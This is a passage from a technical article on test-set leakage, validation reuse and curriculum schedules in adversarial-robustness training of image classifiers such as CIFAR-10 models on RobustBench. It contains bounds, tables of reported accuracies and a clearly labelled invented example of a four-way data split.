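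Wang and colleagues chose EDM for its FID score, which measures how closely the features of generated pictures resemble those of real ones. Lower is better, and EDM scored 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the generator used in earlier work. This choice involved the test set only if the real pictures were test images rather than training images. In that case, it was another instance of model selection on the test set, but it did not leak test data into the weights.

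Leakage is harder to rule out in their experiment on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. With one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training set, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 23.40% robust accuracy. With images from a generator trained on ImageNet, it reached 31.30%. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have trained on some of the test images. Most of the gain probably comes from that generator's much larger training set, but leakage may have contributed. Wang and colleagues disclose which generator they used, so an outsider could check by comparing its training images with the test images.

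RobustBench's note on the leading CIFAR-10 entry lists 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every official training image. The note doesn't include the generator's name or its training data, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard alone whether leakage is possible.

### What the extra-data column marks

RobustBench's extra-data column marks entries that trained on real images from outside the dataset. On the CIFAR-10 l-infinity list, 22 entries are noted as using between one million and 300 million additional synthetic images in training, and none of them is marked. The network of Carmon and colleagues is marked because it trained on 500,000 images from Tiny Images.

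The column is not entirely consistent. The MeanSparse network in second place is marked, while its base network in first place is not.

Readers therefore can't infer much about leakage from whether an entry is marked, because a marked entry may have used carefully filtered extra images and an unmarked one may have used a generator trained on almost anything. To judge an entry, a reader needs to know the source of the images, the filter and its threshold, and the generator's training data. The column doesn't include any of this information.

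### How much leakage could raise robust accuracy

Nearly all measurements so far concern clean accuracy. The effect on robust accuracy could be larger, because robust models have more errors left to correct, or smaller, because a model that has memorised an image may still misclassify some altered versions of it.

A simple calculation gives a limit. Let $R$ be the measured robust accuracy and $q$ the share of test images with a near-copy in the training data. Even if the network classified every one of these correctly under attack, its accuracy on the remaining images would be at least

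$$\frac{R-q}{1-q}$$

The CIFAR-10 leader has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and Barz and Denzler found that 2.86% of the test images have near-copies in the training data. If the model classifies all of those images correctly under attack, its accuracy on the rest is 72.9%, so the near-copies can add at most 0.8 points. With the 10% figure from Ilyas and colleagues, they can add at most 2.9 points. For the CIFAR-100 leader, with 42.66% robust accuracy and 8.91% duplicates, the limit is 5.6 points. These are worst cases, and they leave out any further copies that extra training data might contain. They are still larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries.

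*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* has the most relevant measurement. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers removed only exact duplicates of test images from their extra data. Robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2% higher in all experiments than with the stricter filter they used later. This is good evidence that near-copies can affect robust accuracy. But the stricter filter also removed many pictures that only resembled a test image, some of which may have been useful training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing near-copies from the effect of losing useful data.

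Ghamizi and colleagues measured a much more extreme case. They fine-tuned robust networks with adversarial training, partly on images chosen by various test-selection methods, and then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the leaky version, some of the fine-tuning images came from those same test images. These are their results for two networks, the one from Carmon and colleagues and a WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images.

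| Network | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without leakage | Fine-tuned with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 63.4% | 57.6% | 96.2% |

Fine-tuning made both networks less robust, but an evaluator who used the leaky test would have concluded that it helped. Seven of the 30 software-testing papers that Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed had evaluated retrained models on the same pictures used to produce the retraining data. The experiment also shows that a network can memorise test images during adversarial training well enough to withstand AutoAttack on nearly all of them. It doesn't measure the effect of 3% of the test images having an imperfect copy among 50,000 training images.

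### A test on one fixed model

A design from a malware study could answer this. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined datasets that represent computer programs as pictures, usually by turning bytes into pixels. They compared one trained network's accuracy on test images that had a near-copy in the training set with its accuracy on those that didn't. Because the network is the same in both cases, the amount of training data can't explain any difference.

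Leaked images might belong to easier classes, so Larson and Leach reweighted the results to give leaked and non-leaked images the same mix of malware families. Accuracy on the leaked images was still 20.75 points higher on one dataset and 32.94 points higher on another. On two of the seven datasets, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Larson and Leach did not attack the networks, so these figures are for clean accuracy only.

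The same test would be straightforward for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

1. Run AutoAttack on a network from RobustBench and record the outcome for each of the 10,000 test images.
2. Use Barz and Denzler's published list to separate the images with a duplicate in the training set from those without one.
3. Compare robust accuracy within each class $c$, and average the differences using the class mix of the duplicated images:

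$$\text{gap} = \sum_c w_c\,\big(a_c^{\text{dup}} - a_c^{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $a_c$ is robust accuracy in class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the duplicated images. The weights are needed because the duplicates are spread unevenly across classes. Barz and Denzler found 59 among the frogs and only 11 among the cats. With 286 images and a robust accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the test would reliably detect only gaps of more than five or six points. A smaller gap would barely change the overall score, because the duplicates make up 2.86% of the test images and even a six-point gap on them would add less than 0.2 points.

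Duplicated pictures may still be easier than others in the same class. To check this, a researcher could train a second network without the training copies and see whether the gap disappears. Larson and Leach also retrained their networks after placing each group of near-copies entirely on one side of the split, and accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven datasets. For models trained on extra data, the researcher would first have to search that data for copies of the test images, which is possible only if the developers release it.

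### Classifying common practices

"Depends on disclosure" in the table means that the practice may leak test images, and outsiders can tell whether it did only if the developers say what they used.

| Practice | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning on test images, attacked or not | Leakage | The network can memorise the pictures used for its final score |
| Training on all of CINIC-10 and testing on CIFAR-10 | Leakage | CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10 test images |
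| Training on the official CIFAR training set as it is | Leakage, shared by all entries | At least 3% of CIFAR-10 and 9% of CIFAR-100 test images have a near-copy in it |
| Adding pictures from Tiny Images after removing only exact duplicates | Leakage | Cropped or recoloured copies of test images remain |
| Adding pictures from Tiny Images after removing near-copies | Depends on disclosure | The result depends on the filter and its threshold |
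| Pre-training on a large web dataset | Depends on disclosure | Overlap with test sets ranges from under 1% to more than 20% |
| Adding synthetic images from a generator trained only on the official training set | Not new leakage | The generator can only repeat copies that are already in the training set |
| Adding synthetic images from a generator trained on other data | Depends on disclosure | The generator may have trained on test images |
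| Adding declared extra data that does not overlap with the test set | Not leakage | The advantage is real and carries over to new pictures |
| Choosing a checkpoint or generator by its score on test images | Not leakage | This is model selection on the test set; the test images are not training data |

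## Curriculum adversarial training: deciding when to make the attack harder

Curriculum adversarial training makes the attack harder in stages. Some versions decide when to move on by measuring robust accuracy on images outside the training set. The network never trains on those images, but each decision affects all later training. If the images come from the test set, the final score is measured on data that guided the training. This influence is less direct than training on leaked test images, but it does change the weights, unlike choosing a checkpoint by its test score.

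### Eight lessons, from no attack to seven steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, argued that a network trained against a strong attack from the start overfits to that attack. They therefore began with weak attacks, using the number of PGD steps $k$ as the measure of strength. Their PGD($k$) starts from the unmodified image and takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$, so a colour value reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way. PGD(0) is no attack at all. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at PGD(7), which gives eight stages, or "lessons", numbered 0 to 7. Lesson $l$ works as follows:

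1. Train for one epoch on images attacked with PGD($l$).
2. Measure accuracy on the validation images, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack from PGD(0) to PGD($l$).
3. Repeat both steps until this accuracy has not risen for 10 epochs.
4. Restore the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy.
5. Raise $l$ by one and start the next lesson from those weights.

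For a validation set $V$ and a network $f$, the accuracy in the second step is

$$\text{acc}_l = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ \min_{0\le i\le l}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathrm{PGD}_i(x))=y\big]$$

Suppose that in lesson 3 this accuracy peaks at the sixth epoch. Training continues to the sixteenth. The program then discards the last ten epochs and starts lesson 4 from the weights of the sixth.

The measurement includes the weaker attacks because a network can lose its robustness to them as training continues. On SVHN, where the curriculum went up to PGD(10), accuracy under PGD(6) was almost 100% after lesson 7 and below 10% in lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attack strengths within each batch, so a batch of 200 images in lesson 7 contains 25 for each of the eight strengths.

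### At least 80 looks at the validation images

Each lesson ends after ten epochs without improvement, so eight lessons require at least 80 measurements on the validation images. In practice the number is higher, because accuracy usually rises for a while first.

These measurements affect the network only by determining which epoch the program restores in each lesson. If any of 30 epochs could be best, then for a given training set and random seed, the curriculum could end in $30^8$, or about 660 billion, different networks, and the validation images determine which one the developer gets.

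A standard result in statistics limits how misleading the score on those images can be. If there are $M$ possible networks and $n$ images, then with probability $1-\delta$ the measured accuracy of every network is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy under the same attack. With 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for a single network fixed in advance, 2.1 points for the best of 200 checkpoints and 3.9 points for the curriculum.

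These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. As in the checkpoint example, one choice among five serious candidates adds about 0.26 points. Eight such choices would add about two points if all the luck carried over from lesson to lesson, but most of it probably doesn't, because each new lesson changes the weights considerably.

Using test images to decide when to make the attack harder in effect fits the curriculum to those images through a series of small decisions. The network isn't trained on gradients from the images, so it can't memorise their labels as it could with leaked data. But running a stronger attack on the same images at the end would not remove the bias, because they were used to help select the network.

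Cai and colleagues mention separate validation and test curves, so they presumably used different images for the two. They don't give the size or source of the validation set.

### How much the curriculum contributed

Cai and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 65.93% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.39% for plain adversarial training. To count towards robust accuracy, an image had to withstand PGD with up to 100 steps, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, and black-box attacks. Most of the gain depended on an added step that rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels (four bits) before classification.

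| Training of the ResNet-50 | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum with mixed strengths | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum made the network less robust than plain training did. The full method gained 63 points from rounding, which is suspicious because rounding masks gradients. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had broken rounding when it was the only defence, but argue that it helps here by leaving the attacker fewer distinct images. That may be part of the explanation, but testing it would require an attack designed for the rounding step.

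*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reprints a less favourable result from 2019. A WideResNet-32-10 trained with the curriculum had 46.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.80% for plain adversarial training, but did 4.5 points worse under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its clean accuracy was 77.43%, about 11 points below that of the original ResNet-50, so the set-ups probably differed in more than the architecture.

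### Later ways of setting the difficulty

Dynamic adversarial training, a 2019 method by Wang, Ma and colleagues, measures difficulty by how close an attack has come to the best change it can find. Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, trace the measure to the Frank-Wolfe gap, a quantity from optimisation theory. For an l-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, a current change $\delta$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss, that gap is

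$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle$$

The first term is the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for any allowed change, and the second is the increase it predicts for the current change. Take two colour values with gradients 3 and −1 and a budget of 8 levels. The best change, +8 and −8, has a predicted increase of 32. An attack that has moved the first value by +8 and left the second alone has a predicted increase of 24, so the gap is 8. A large gap means a weak attack, and the curriculum requires smaller gaps as training goes on. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developer must still choose how small the gap should be at each stage.

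Friendly adversarial training sets the difficulty separately for each training image. PGD runs for at most ten steps but stops $\tau$ steps after the network first gets the image wrong. With $\tau = 1$, an image that fools the network after three steps receives one more step and then goes into the batch. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training examples get harder without any validation data.

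The developer has to choose $\tau$. For a 120-epoch run, Zhang and colleagues started at 0 and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90. They reported the network from the last epoch rather than selecting a checkpoint. However, they based their recommended range for $\tau$, 0 to 3, on plots of test accuracy, in which larger values lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. The test images therefore had some influence on the settings, though far less than if every stage had depended on them.

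Progressive hardening, which Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner developed independently in 2020, also stops the attack early. Sarkar and colleagues describe its difficulty as a parameter that rises gradually during training.

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) uses a curriculum that makes the labels more detailed without changing the attack budget. Its dataset, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 species. The network first learns to tell three kingdoms apart, then moves through phylum, class, order, family and genus to species. When a category splits, each new category starts with the classifier weights of its parent. Jeanneret and colleagues fixed the changes of level at 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of the training run, which leaves the last 65% for species.

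They also reported which images they used for each decision. The dataset has 189,404 training images, 42,140 validation images and 42,756 test images. For each of three budgets, they tried 16 combinations of settings with the curriculum and 16 without it, and kept the network of each kind that did best under 50-step PGD on the validation images. They also used validation images to compare different spacings of the stages. In their main final comparison, on the test images, the curriculum improved average robust accuracy by 1.45 to 1.91 points, depending on the type of attack.

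Sarkar and colleagues use another kind of curriculum, which avoids repeated attack steps during training. A trained "teacher" network marks the pixels that matter most for the correct label. The new network learns to base its decisions on the top 90% of these pixels, then 80%, and so on down to 50%, with the same preset number of epochs at each stage.

| Method | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
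| Cai and colleagues | Number of PGD steps | After 10 epochs without a better validation score |
| Dynamic adversarial training | Permitted gap to the best change | At stages that the developer sets |
| Friendly adversarial training | PGD steps for each image | When the network resists longer, and at preset epochs |
| Progressive hardening | A difficulty parameter | Gradually during training |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | Detail of the labels | At preset shares of the run |
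| Sarkar and colleagues | Share of pixels that should matter | After a preset number of epochs |

Of these methods, the original curriculum most clearly needs validation images during training. A preset schedule needs none while it runs, but the developer still has to choose the schedule. Trying several on the test set and publishing the best would again misuse the test data, and this would be harder to notice because the published code would contain only a list of epochs.

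### What a fair comparison needs

RobustBench has CIFAR-10 l-infinity entries for friendly training and progressive hardening, but not for the original curriculum, dynamic adversarial training or the teacher-guided method. The table adds three networks trained without a curriculum. All the scores come from AutoAttack.

| Training method | WideResNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
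| Friendly adversarial training | 34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| PGD training, early-stopped | 34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training, early-stopped | 34-10 | 85.74% | 51.77% |
| Progressive hardening | 34-10 | 86.84% | 50.72% |

The fourth row, from *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), changes how the other rows compare. On the leaderboard, friendly training is only 0.09 points ahead of early-stopped PGD training, but the PGD network is twice as wide. At equal width, friendly training leads by 1.7 points. Progressive hardening is about one point less robust than the early-stopped network of the same size but has 1.1 points more clean accuracy.

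The curriculum may not account for all of those 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also combined friendly training with other loss functions, including TRADES, and reported 84.39% clean accuracy for that combination with a training budget of 16/255. Friendly training alone reached 87.00% at that budget, so the leaderboard entry, at 84.52%, is probably a combined version. If it used TRADES, it should be compared with TRADES, and its lead is only 0.43 points (or slightly more, because the TRADES entry has the smaller budget of 0.031).

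Most of friendly training's gain over plain adversarial training comes from doubling the training budget, although friendly training may make such a large budget usable. With a budget of 8/255, friendly training alone had 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD, hardly more than the 45.80% of plain adversarial training. With 16/255, it had 49.86%. The figures for plain training match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 using an older training set-up.

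Tables that combine results from several papers can introduce errors. Sarkar and colleagues list friendly training with 87.00% clean accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the two figures come from different networks. The row therefore makes the method appear to lose less clean accuracy than it did.

To test a curriculum fairly, a developer should train networks with and without it, using the same architecture, images, loss function and largest budget. Both methods need equally careful tuning and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary. The developer should also train a network on the same mixture of attack strengths in random order, since the premise of a curriculum is that the order matters. Cai and colleagues included something close to this in their "mixed strengths" row. The curriculum beat it by 26 points with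 rounding but lost to it by 36 points without rounding.

### What held-out images cost

The 2023 trajectory paper measured the cost of holding out more images for a method that depends on them. During the second half of a 200-epoch run, the method repeatedly looks back at the last four blocks of 400 batches. It multiplies the weight changes from each block by factors between 0 and 1, choosing factors that give a low loss on attacked held-out images. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD:

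| Held-out images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.97% | 55.83% |
| 2,000 | 84.30% | 55.56% |
| 4,000 | 83.90% | 55.10% |
| 8,000 | 84.17% | 54.58% |

Holding out 7,000 more images lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points and had no clear effect on clean accuracy. The likely reason is the smaller training set, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Three runs with different random validation samples gave accuracies of 52.01%, 52.36% and 52.11% under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, a standard deviation of 0.18 points. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 0.13 points. The 0.27-point difference between holding out 1,000 and 2,000 images could therefore be noise, but the full drop of 1.25 points almost certainly isn't.

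Training images don't work for these decisions, although using them would avoid the need to hold images out. When *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* replaced the held-out images with the same number of training images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.96% to 41.02%, below the 42.48% of plain adversarial training without early stopping. Because of robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images can't be used to decide when to stop.

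The same experiments also suggest that heavy reuse of a validation set need not harm the network. The method fits 24 factors at a time on this architecture and more than 500 over the whole run, all on the same 1,000 images. The network's accuracy on the test images was still 1.5 points above that of early stopping. Because of the reuse, however, the score on the 1,000 images is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new ones.

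### Splitting CIFAR-10 four ways

The following division of CIFAR-10 is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Images | Use |
|---|---|
| 46,000 training images | Setting the weights |
| 2,000 training images | Steering the curriculum |
| 2,000 training images | Choosing the final model |
| 10,000 test images | One final evaluation |

Suppose a developer wants to compare a fixed schedule with two versions of the curriculum, one that waits 10 epochs before moving on and one that waits 3. Both versions use the 2,000 steering images for their stage decisions. She then tests the three finished networks on the 2,000 selection images. The results are invented:

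| Network | Looks at the steering images | Accuracy on steering images | Accuracy on selection images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0 | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| Curriculum, 10-epoch wait | 112 | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| Curriculum, 3-epoch wait | 41 | 52.9% | 52.3% |

The version with the 10-epoch wait scores highest on the steering images, but it also had the most chances to score well on them by luck, while the fixed schedule had none. None of the three versions used the selection images during training, so the developer can compare them fairly on those images, and she picks the version with the 3-epoch wait. She then runs AutoAttack on the test images once and publishes the result, say 51.8%, even though it is lower than 52.3%. If she adjusts the waiting time after seeing that result, she is using the test images as another validation set.

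With 2,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two networks' scores is about 0.7 points if their results differ on 10% of the images. The choice between the two curricula is therefore close to random, but the test score is still a fair estimate for whichever network she picked.

The two validation sets can also use different attacks. By Melis and colleagues' timing, AutoAttack takes about 80 minutes for 2,000 images on a robust network, so 80 evaluations would take more than four days. The curriculum's own attacks take 840 gradient steps per image over the minimum of 80 evaluations, about a fifth of the computation of a single full AutoAttack run. A developer can use PGD to decide when to make the attack harder and save AutoAttack for the selection images, where it could expose a network that has learned to resist only short PGD runs.

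In the trajectory experiments, holding out 4,000 images instead of 1,000 lowered the score by 0.7 points. The developer can recover some of this loss by recording the epoch at which each lesson ended and retraining on all 50,000 images with that schedule. She then has no held-out images to check the new run, so she has to use its last checkpoint.

If she trains on generated images, a public generator trained on all 50,000 official training images may reproduce some of the 4,000 she set aside for validation. This would make her validation scores too high but would not affect her test score.

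### Holding out attack types

Testing a claim about unforeseen attacks requires holding out attack types as well as images, because any attack that influenced the developer's decisions belongs to their knowledge set.

If Cai and colleagues had validated their model only against the attacks in its curriculum, they would have missed almost all of its failure against stronger ones. After training with mixed attack strengths and without rounding, their ResNet-50 classified 73.36% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all attacks from PGD(0) to PGD(7). With stronger attacks included, accuracy was 2.85%, although the threat model was the same and many of the added attacks were PGD with more steps.

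Cai and colleagues found the failure with their evaluation attacks, used rounding to address it, and chose four bits because that worked best in their evaluation. This is a normal way to develop a defence, but it means the evaluation attacks helped shape the defence, so the 65.93% is a score against known attacks.

A developer could split the nine attack types in MultiRobustBench into training, validation and test groups, as she does with the images. She might train with l-infinity and l-2 attacks and use them to decide when to make the attack harder, then choose the final model using ReColor as a stand-in for unforeseen attacks, and keep the elastic and StAdv attacks for the test. It makes sense to reserve those two together because both move pixels, so tuning on one would probably help against the other and make the test easier than it looked.

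A reserved attack type can stop being a valid held-out test if the developer uses it to choose the order of the training attacks, even if no network trains on it. Suppose the curriculum trains on four attacks, one after another, and the developer tries all 24 possible orders, measuring each network's accuracy under the reserved elastic attack. If the average accuracy is 20% and real differences between the orders give a standard deviation of two points, the best order will reach about 24%.

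This gain comes from real differences between the networks, not from luck in choosing a checkpoint, so it would largely survive on new images. But it might not carry over to a new attack, because an order that happens to suit elastic changes may be only average against StAdv, or worse. The 24% correctly measures robustness to elastic attacks, but it no longer measures how the network handles an attack its developer didn't prepare for.

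Some recent methods for training against several attacks choose automatically which attack to use. For example, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling bases each choice on the model's robustness to all 21 attacks on its list, so all 21 count as known, even those it rarely trains on. A test of unforeseen robustness would need an attack type outside the list.

### When one validation set is enough

Splitting the validation images in two leaves fewer for each purpose, and many projects don't need it. A developer can use one set both to steer the curriculum and to choose the final model, as long as she doesn't use the test images for either purpose or present the validation score as a result. Some of her choices may be slightly worse because they rest partly on luck, but the test score will still be fair.

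The case for a second set is strongest when the candidates have used the first one to different degrees, as in the invented comparison above. In the study by Jeanneret and colleagues, one validation set was enough because both methods had 16 combinations of settings to choose from at each budget, the stages changed at fixed points, and the set was large. With 42,140 images, picking the best of 16 equally good networks would inflate the score by about 0.2 points if any two disagreed on 10% of the images, while the curriculum's advantage on those images was between 1.0 and 1.8 points.

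A curriculum with a preset schedule may need no validation images if the developer always keeps the last checkpoint. The schedule must then come from theory, another dataset or earlier work that didn't tune it on the same test images.
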